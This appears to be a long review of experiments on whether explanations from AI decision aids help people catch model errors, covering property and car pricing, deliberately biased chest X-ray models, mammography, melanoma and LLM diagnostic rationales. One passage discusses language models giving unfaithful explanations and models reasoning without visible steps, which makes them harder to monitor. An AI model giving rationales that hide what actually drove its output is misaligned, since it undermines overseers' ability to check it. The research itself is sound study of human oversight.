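The warning result fits the overload account but does not prove it. The short formula contains only three numbers, which is little to take in. If crowded screens cause people to miss mistakes, people should have corrected the inflated prices clearly less well with the eight-input formula than with the short one, but the number of inputs had no strong effect on these corrections. The number of inputs did matter for the ordinary apartments, where people with the long formula did worst on every measure in the first two experiments.

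Alternatively, the formula may persuade people. Seeing that three bathrooms at $350,000 each add up to $1,050,000 gives them a reason for the high price that they would not get from the price alone. A warning about the odd combination would weaken that reason as well as draw attention to the bathrooms, so the fourth experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Recording where people looked might have separated them, but the researchers did not do this.

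Other studies of property prices suggest that the form of an explanation matters as well as its length. In *LEAFAGE* (2018), people rated a house-price model as more transparent when they saw a chart of how important each feature was, but they did worse on a test of their understanding than people who saw no explanation. Some of those who saw both the chart and a set of similar houses felt overwhelmed and ignored one of the two. One of five property professionals interviewed for *Comparables XAI* (2026) also said that "less information makes it easier to compare".

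*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports a better result with counterfactual explanations, which describe how the inputs would have to change for the output to change. People who saw a version of these explanations that gave ranges of values estimated house prices more accurately than a control group.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that such systems flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and hide the workings until someone asks for them. The fourth experiment supports flagging, the third gives indirect support to asking for estimates first, and none of the experiments tested hiding the workings. Flags would not have caught the asthma error, though, because a pneumonia patient with asthma is not an unusual case.

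The experiments do not count against readable models in general, because the formula let the researchers find the bathroom problem. In a pilot study, they also noticed that people who had seen the short formula gave first estimates for new apartments that were closer to the model's price, before seeing that price, apparently because they had learned the weights. An earlier version of the paper (2018) describes this as a potential benefit of simple, transparent models. Learning the weights would also carry the model's faults into people's own judgement.

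### Car prices from a system that was wrong half the time

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for a psychological reason why explanations might lead people to accept bad advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Of these participants, 102 also saw a SHAP explanation of the AI's answer, which the researchers limited to a few features to avoid overloading them. The other 98 saw only the answer.

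The AI was a random forest that classified 98% of test cars correctly. That left too few errors to study, so the researchers altered some of the input data to make it fail, and set its accuracy in the experiment at 50%. Participants never learned how well they or the AI had done.

Participants answered twice, so Matschak and colleagues could count how often the AI's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it did the reverse. Over the twelve cars, the average participant switched from wrong to right 0.60 times and from right to wrong almost exactly once. About half of the participants never switched from right to wrong.

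Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with statements about the AI on a seven-point scale. The statements covered how clear its reasoning was (perceived transparency), how competent it was (trust) and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then used mediation analysis to connect these ratings to the switches.

Mediation analysis splits the association between two variables into a direct part and indirect parts that run through other variables. The size of an indirect part is the strength of the link from the first variable to the intermediate variable, multiplied by the strength of the link from the intermediate variable to the outcome.

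| Route from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Strength |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through assigning responsibility to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The direct figure compares people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome. In this comparison, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. Together, these indirect associations outweighed the direct one, so people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall.

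Matschak and colleagues draw on research showing that people examine evidence more carefully when they expect to have to justify their decision. If an explanation makes it seem that the AI made the decision, the user may feel less need to check. A hospital or bank that adds explanations to help staff account for their decisions might therefore make them feel less accountable.

Perceived transparency was also associated with more helpful switches, and the total association was almost the same size (+0.174). People who found the AI transparent seem to have followed it more often whether it was right or wrong. Following an AI more often does little good when it is right half the time, unlike in the earlier example with 100 cases, where the system was usually right.

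### What the survey answers cannot settle

Matschak and colleagues decided at random who saw an explanation, so a difference between the two groups would be good evidence of what explanations do. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly with making harmful switches (0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people) and helpful switches (0.039). Explanations made the AI seem only modestly more transparent (0.192).

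The larger estimated effects are all effects of perceived transparency, which was not randomly assigned. Participants rated perceived transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after judging the cars. Some people may be inclined to think well of computers, and would then rate the AI highly on everything and also follow its advice.

Following the AI could also have influenced the responsibility ratings, rather than the other way round. One of the statements about responsibility was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation", and someone who had changed several answers to match the AI's would be right to agree.

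The researchers' model fitted the data better than two alternatives in which trust and responsibility interacted or influenced each other. Neither alternative included an effect of the switches on the ratings. Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues explain in *That's a Lot to Process!* that measures of fit cannot show which causal model is right, so even a wider comparison would not have settled the question.

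The shift of responsibility is therefore a plausible hypothesis with some support. A direct test would assign responsibility at random, for instance by telling only some participants that they will have to defend their answers. Matschak and colleagues propose a related safeguard, an on-screen reminder that the final decision is the user's, but did not test it. They also propose that users record their own judgement before seeing the explanation, but their participants already did this and still made more harmful switches than helpful ones.

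### Lay participants, low stakes and no feedback

Both experiments tested members of the public. An estate agent would probably see more quickly that a third bathroom does not add $350,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment. The participants who estimated car prices had little knowledge they could use to check the explanations, and they rated the task's difficulty at 5.78 out of 7.

But explanations also influence professionals. *Please Take Over* reports that real estate agents were more inclined to delegate apartment valuations to an AI system when it was explainable. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had property experts estimate listing prices for real German apartments and paid them based on their decisions. They concluded that feature-based explanations can let AI systems reshape how users make sense of information. Both findings make it risky to assume that expertise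 protects people from being swayed, though neither shows that professionals would miss an obvious error.

The stakes were low in both studies. The apartment participants received the same payment however wrong they were, and some may have been careless. Carelessness alone cannot explain the main result, because participants were randomly assigned to see the formula or not, so careless people should have ended up in every group. But it could have made the harm larger, since people with more to lose might have read both the formula and the apartment's details properly. An experiment with credit applicants had a similar result, so the harm is not limited to property prices.

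The lack of feedback probably matters most. In the apartment experiments, people saw real sale prices during practice, but only for ordinary apartments. The unusual apartments came last in the first three experiments because people trust a model less once they have seen it fail. The results therefore show how people handle a model's first big mistake. Regular users might learn to watch for later ones.

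The car-price participants received no feedback, so they could not discover that the AI was wrong half the time. An explanation was one of their few clues to its competence. Many real decisions also provide little feedback. A lender who rejects an applicant, for example, never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

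## Clinicians advised by a deliberately biased diagnostic model

In a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with help from AI. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, and they showed about half of the clinicians heat maps that should have revealed the bias. Those clinicians diagnosed patients hardly more accurately than the others.

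### Nine patients with acute respiratory failure

In an online survey, each clinician read descriptions of nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had each caused the respiratory failure, and a patient could have more than one of these conditions. According to MDedge's medical news report *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, this made three assessments per case, and accuracy was the share of assessments that were correct.

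Clinicians saw the first two cases without AI, to establish a baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model that the team had trained to be reasonably accurate and three from a biased one. The last case included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps laid over the X-rays. The study therefore had a comparison group that saw only the predictions, as well as model errors that the researchers knew about in advance.

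The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The team had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia prediction. Low bone density is a sign of age, so the heat maps highlighted bones such as the vertebrae instead of the lungs.

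| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine assessments with the biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points means about one extra wrong diagnosis per person. MDedge reports that most of the loss was in specificity, the ability to rule out diseases a patient does not have. One would expect this if clinicians believed a model that predicted pneumonia in everyone over 80.

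Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The upper end of that interval is almost two-thirds of the loss, so the study does not rule out a substantial benefit. It does show that clinicians cannot be counted on to notice even a blatant fault. It is also unclear whether heat maps help when the model is good, since the difference between gains of 2.9 and 4.4 points is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures.

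The heat maps did not cause the 9.1-point loss, since clinicians who saw the biased predictions without them lost 11.3 points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 position paper, therefore goes too far when it cites the loss as part of a case that transparency can be counterproductive.

### Why a highlighted spine raised no alarm

Jabbour told MDedge that the team had meant the faulty maps to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. To do that, a clinician has to look at the map as well as the score and know that the colours mark what drove the prediction. The clinician then has to recognise that bones are no evidence of pneumonia and trust that judgement enough to overrule the score.

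*AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Someone unaware of this bias is unlikely to think of the patient's age when looking at a highlighted vertebra.

The heat map does not reveal the model's age bias, because it shows only a location. A coloured vertebra could mean that the model responded to bone density, to the sharp edge of the bone or to something else in the same place. In a readable model like the pneumonia GAM, the same bias would appear as a jump in the age curve at 80, which a doctor could see and question.

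Clinicians also have good reason not to reject a prediction just because its saliency map looks odd, since correct predictions often come with odd maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They checked whether the hottest point of each map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. For abnormalities correctly detected at Stanford, it did so 69% of the time for one network and only 15% for the other.

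A well-placed map doesn't guarantee a correct finding either. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated the networks' correct positive findings from their false alarms. The AUC was between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the network and hospital, so the maps were often no better than guessing. The networks' confidence, measured by how far a score lay above the cut-off for a positive finding, did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69. At the Hanoi hospitals, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%.

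Chapagai and colleagues attribute confident false alarms to something in the image that looks like disease and usually lies in the chest, as real disease does. One of the two networks divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid, calculates how much each square counts towards the disease and averages the results to produce the score. Its map displays the positive contributions, so it shows the same evidence as the score and can't serve as a second opinion. No doctors took part in this study, so it does not show how they would have used the maps.

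### Radiologists and a make-believe AI

Wrong advice can mislead specialists even when it comes without an explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggestion from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

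| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions raise the figures in the left-hand column while wrong ones lower those in the right-hand column. Since every image came with a suggestion, nobody knows how these radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classifies evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs confirming.

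An eye-tracking study suggests one way this happens. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) dropped from 71% to 39% when an AI system failed to mark cancers on mammograms. They also looked at these images less. A radiologist who searches only briefly has little chance of discovering that the AI is wrong.

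### What US rules expect of the doctor

American law gives considerable weight to clinicians' ability to check software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a patient's records, and it must support a health professional's judgement, not replace it. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

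To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for and which inputs it uses. They should describe in plain language how it works, what data they developed it on and how it performed in clinical studies, including any patient groups for whom it is untested or unreliable. For each patient, the software should show relevant details and point out missing inputs. FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most important information first.

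FDA asks for much more than the heat maps tested in the JAMA study. Test results for different groups of patients, for example, could reveal an age bias that a heat map colouring a vertebra does not. The study's model would not have been exempt, because software that analyses X-rays is always a device. But FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and such a program could have the same age bias.

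The condition assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will do so and will notice when it is wrong. FDA does not require evidence of this. It says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. A test of whether clinicians can find and understand the information would not show whether they reject bad advice.

The FDA considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, to be worse under time pressure, so it excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption. That is sensible, but time pressure cannot be the only cause. The biased model still misled participants in Jabbour's study, who were answering a web survey with no real patient waiting.

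The latest revision calls for slightly less disclosure than the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), a legal commentary, developers now need to give only a summary of their approach, with enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. The exemption has an odd effect on accountability, because a developer who discloses enough can avoid FDA scrutiny, which leaves more of the checking to individual doctors.

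### Would better explanations or more training help?

Better explanations than the heat maps in the JAMA study might help doctors catch a model's errors, but the format doctors like best may not be the one that helps. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) compared visual, written and combined explanations in a survey of 33 physicians. The physicians preferred a box around the suspicious area together with a written report, but across all the methods, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses.

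*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not significant. In another experiment, counterfactual explanations did better than two methods that highlight parts of an image, but the 118 participants were not experts, and the experiment measured understanding, trust and satisfaction. Some clinical studies report that explanations improve decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites one in which explanations raised a combined score for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, although such a score can rise even when people catch fewer errors.

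Training is another common proposal. RSNA, the radiologists' society, reports that Dratsch suggested teaching users how the system reasons, along with showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows that training is not enough. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers had inserted serious errors into some of ChatGPT's suggestions, and physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

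Doctors may not learn a system's faults on the job either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a July 2026 paper, reports that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions. Its participants saw how patients fared after treatment, which is more feedback than the people estimating car prices got. They did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and may have assumed that someone had.

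### Hiding the wrong advice

The Michigan team's follow-up study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), tested withholding some predictions instead of explaining them. In the study, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, handling three cases alone and six with AI. Three of the AI-assisted cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, the system withheld the potentially harmful ones and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

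| Decisions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The last two rows are shares of the decisions in which the patient did not need the treatment and did need it, respectively. Withholding bad predictions stopped clinicians from overtreating, but they missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the bad predictions. When the AI showed no prediction for a disease, they may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition.

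The test also favored the method because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The system therefore withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A system used in a hospital would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

### Testing the model before doctors use it

Jabbour told MDedge that her preferred remedy includes careful validation to find biased behaviour before a model is deployed. This would have caught the age bias. In an invented example, a tester runs the model on 100 patients over 80, 40 of whom have pneumonia. The model flags all 100, and the 60 false alarms stand out when the tester breaks down the results by age. This check doesn't require anyone to interpret a heat map or notice the problem while treating a patient.

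Validation can also miss errors. It reveals an age bias only if the tester thinks to compare age groups and the test data contain the right answers. Such a test would have missed the asthma error, which doctors found by reading a model. Validation and readable models reveal different mistakes, which is a reason to use both where a readable model is available.

Testing a model once is not enough. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one of their networks to Stanford, it flagged only 0.8% of patients with fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4%. The network still ranked sick patients above healthy ones fairly well, but the cut-off from the original hospital no longer suited its scores. A hospital that checks for this problem can correct it with a sample of its own cases. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that had an AUC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it.

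The most convincing tests measure clinicians and software together. A Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, so it cannot show whether the women were better off overall. But it did measure how many cancers radiologists and software find together, which does not depend on any radiologist's ability to explain a particular output. A 2025 scoping review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, provides similar evidence, finding more consistent effects from whether the AI was correct, and from clinicians' prior attitudes to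 AI, than from explainability.

Validation also changes who has to answer for errors. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Providers have an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but they are right that a doctor who sees one patient at a time is badly placed to find a pattern of errors. Hospitals would still have to do part of the work, because a developer needs cases from a hospital to set the right cut-off for it.

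## Skin cancer and radiology: explanations that sometimes helped

Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, and in its early stages it is hard to tell from a nevus, or ordinary mole. A heat map shows a doctor where in an image a model found its evidence, but the doctor has to guess what the evidence was. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a program designed to avoid this guesswork. It names the features it detects, in terms dermatologists use, and outlines each one on the image.

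The explanations did not make clinicians significantly more accurate. A year later, many of the same researchers tested an improved program with 76 dermatologists, and this time accuracy rose (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*).

### Features a dermatologist can look for

To create the training data, 14 dermatologists examined 3,611 magnified photographs of melanomas and moles whose diagnoses they knew from biopsies. For each photograph, they chose from a fixed list the features that justified the diagnosis and marked them on the image. Signs of melanoma include grey patterns, black dots near the edge and blood vessels of several shapes. A single pattern in a single colour points to a mole.

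The program learned to predict these features. In the first study, it diagnosed melanoma whenever it detected at least two melanoma features, so anyone could check the last step. The earlier step of deciding whether a feature was present still happened inside a neural network. During training, the researchers penalised the network when the image regions that influenced it differed from the ones the dermatologists had marked. The program was about as accurate as a similar network that predicted the diagnosis directly (81% against 80%).

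Users saw the photograph, the diagnosis, a line of text naming each feature and a white outline around the relevant part of the lesion. The text also labelled the evidence for each feature as strong or weak. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that a coloured heat map hid the lesion.

Both studies measure balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (here, the share of melanomas a doctor identifies correctly) and specificity (the share of moles identified correctly). About 22% of the lesions in the training data were melanomas. A doctor who called every lesion a mole would be right about 78% of the time but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%, the same as guessing.

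Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, although missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. It also leaves out the decision to remove a lesion, which can matter more to the patient than the diagnosis. In the first study, clinicians could call a lesion a mole but recommend removing it to be safe. If it was a melanoma, their diagnosis counted as wrong, even though the patient would have had it removed.

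### A gain in one study but not in the other

In the first study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, diagnosed the same lesions three times. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second and saw the diagnosis and its explanation in the third. At least two weeks passed between rounds, and nobody told them that the lesions were the same. The second study left out the round without AI and tracked dermatologists' eye movements as they each diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas.

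| Balanced accuracy | No AI | AI's diagnosis | AI's diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (2024) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Second study (2025) | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement in the first study came from the AI's diagnosis. The explanations added 0.9 points, which was not significant, but they raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's by 18%. In the second study, the explanations added 2.8 points, which was significant but amounts to less than half a lesion per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

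Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why the second study had better results. Its participants only had to make a diagnosis, whereas those in the first study also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The AI was also more accurate, at 86.5% instead of 81%. Finally, the new program showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas they say the old one showed all its explanations, including weak ones. According to the 2024 paper, however, the old program showed every feature it was confident about, and a weaker one only when there was nothing better. All three reasons are plausible, but neither study tested them separately.

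Some of the gain may also have come from looking at the same lesions again, because everyone saw the explanations last. The researchers reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though the evidence for this comes from radiology. Showing the explanations first to half of the participants would have shown whether the order mattered. The 6-point gain from the AI's diagnosis in the first study has the same weakness, but AI advice has also made dermatologists more accurate in other studies.

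### Did dermatologists catch more of the AI's errors?

In the first study, explanations probably did not help clinicians catch the AI's errors. Clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the AI's wrong diagnoses without an explanation and 67.9% with one. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, the share of errors they caught fell from 37.0% to 32.1%. The difference was not significant, so the explanations may have made no difference or even helped slightly.

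In the second study, the 25 dermatologists tested on site accepted 11 more of the AI's right diagnoses when it gave explanations but caught 2 fewer of its errors, according to a rough estimate from the published counts. They made 400 decisions in each round. With explanations, they agreed with the AI 13 more times (355 instead of 342) and were right about 9 more times (345 instead of 336). Accepting one more right diagnosis adds one to both counts, while catching one more error adds one to the correct decisions and subtracts one from the agreements, so only this combination fits the numbers.

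This estimate assumes that the AI gave the same diagnoses in both rounds, and the gain in this small group was not significant by itself. Still, it suggests that the explanations helped mainly by stopping dermatologists from overruling good advice. That is useful, especially when the AI is usually right, but people who say that explanations let doctors catch mistakes have a different benefit in mind.

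Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, their eyes came to rest on the screen an average of 14.2 times when they agreed and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement raised the count by about the same amount in both rounds, and the higher counts with explanations may only mean that there was more on the screen to look at.

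The trust ratings in the first study were poorly calibrated. On average, clinicians rated their trust in the program's diagnosis at 6.95 out of 10 when it found strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it found only weak evidence, even though the screen showed them when the evidence was weak.

For melanomas, clinicians trusted the AI somewhat more when it named the same features they had chosen in the first round. This is natural, but agreement offers no protection when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. Clinicians often chose different features from one another, and the AI's choices differed from theirs by about as much. On a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical lists), the average overlap was 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same lesion and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI.

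### Three formats for a written explanation

Large language models can give their reasons in full sentences, without a fixed list of features. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether such reasons help radiologists. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and gave each 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Every case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

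The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible diagnoses, here the five most likely, each with a short justification
- a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis, known as a chain of thought

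The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes. The format affected how often the model was right, because a language model may reach a different answer when it writes out intermediate steps. For the differential diagnosis, the table counts only the first item on the list.

| Format | Cases the model got right (of 20) | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
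|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 13 | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 16 | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate cases where the model's explanation was right from cases where it was wrong. With step-by-step explanations, a wrong diagnosis always came with a wrong explanation.

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is one of the better results for explanations in medicine, because the participants were specialists and one comparison group saw the AI's diagnosis with hardly any explanation. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists.

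Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors. It clearly helped more than the differential diagnosis, which listed five possibilities. In the seven cases where the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists who saw the list usually followed it, even though the right diagnosis was second in three of them. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

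But the step-by-step group followed wrong diagnoses about as often as the single-diagnosis group did. If reading the reasoning had helped radiologists spot errors, the step-by-step group should have followed fewer. Its advantage over the single-diagnosis group seems to have come instead from receiving one more correct diagnosis from the model and from being more willing to accept correct diagnoses when the accompanying explanation was flawed (94% against 81%).

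To separate the effect of the format from the model's accuracy, the researchers also looked only at cases in which the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists then scored 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 94.0% with a step-by-step explanation, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues object that this excludes the cases in which AI advice makes the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. The format probably matters, but the experiment can't show how much of the 7.2 points is due to better explanations and how much to better diagnoses.

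There were only 20 cases, with four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, so a few unusual cases could have changed the results a good deal. The model was also an early 2024 version of GPT-4, already old when the radiologists used it in late 2025.

### Can a rationale help if the model did not follow it?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the model's output. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that language models' explanations are often unfaithful, and conclude that unfaithful explanations are of little help in verifying how the model reasoned. Such explanations can still help a doctor verify the diagnosis.

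Suppose a model diagnoses a tapeworm infection from a liver scan. Its explanation is that the scan shows a large cyst with smaller cysts inside it, and that the patient grew up on a sheep farm. A radiologist can look for the smaller cysts and ask the patient about the farm. If both details are correct, the diagnosis has good support, even if the model actually produced it because the scan resembled one in its training data.

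Medical evidence is weaker than a proof, because every sentence in a rationale can be true even if it omits a finding that counts against the diagnosis. The radiologist therefore has to look for missing findings as well as check the stated ones.

An unfaithful rationale also can't reveal a model's hidden weaknesses. A language model that responded to traces of the X-ray machine, as the Mount Sinai model did, could still write a sensible paragraph about the patient's lungs that showed no sign of the fault. An investigator could not rely on such a paragraph to learn why a system had harmed a patient. LIME, by contrast, could expose the program that sorted posts by their message headers because it changed the program's inputs and measured the effect on its output.

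When an AI model explains a diagnosis step by step, it writes the steps before giving the diagnosis. The steps can therefore influence the diagnosis, but they may leave out other factors that influenced it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so doctors may have fewer steps to read in future.

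The melanoma program also became less transparent in one respect as it improved. In the second study, the researchers gave it a separate output for the diagnosis so that it could learn from unannotated photographs. The named features then no longer had to determine the diagnosis, so they became a less reliable guide to why the program classified a lesion as melanoma. Dermatologists could still check whether a lesion had grey patterns, and the explanations helped them more than in the first study.

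### Scrambled reasons for an insulin dose

If doctors use explanations, bad ones should do harm. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this by secretly replacing some explanations with nonsense. Their neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Beside the dose, doctors can open a list of the ten most important influences on it, such as earlier doses and blood sugar readings, which shows how far each one raised or lowered the recommendation. The explanation method extends the one behind SHAP to pairs of inputs.

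Eight clinicians in China chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with its explanation as well. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of an expert panel.

| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from experts' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

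Adding explanations to the AI's dose did not make clinicians' doses significantly more accurate. The improvement over working without AI was significant and concentrated among the four junior clinicians. Confidence rose among both junior and senior clinicians.

To test false explanations, the researchers took 10 cases and shuffled the lists so that each influence appeared with another's number. Experts then checked that none of the results could pass for a rare but real clinical situation. The clinicians still saw the AI's real dose, and nobody told them the explanations were false. AI assistance then helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for the junior clinicians.

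This is the reverse of the experiment with the biased diagnostic models, which paired genuine heat maps with bad predictions. It suggests that the clinicians read the explanations and that the content mattered to them. However, He and colleagues measured the benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A lower score could mean that clinicians chose worse doses, which would be harmful, or that they became less confident when they read nonsense, which would be sensible. The study was also very small, with eight clinicians and 10 cases.

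How the researchers improved their genuine explanations is also a concern. One patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this counted as a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added constraints that penalise such explanations, the same item became a reason to raise the dose. With all the constraints in place, experts judged 74.3% of the items fully correct, up from 52.5%.

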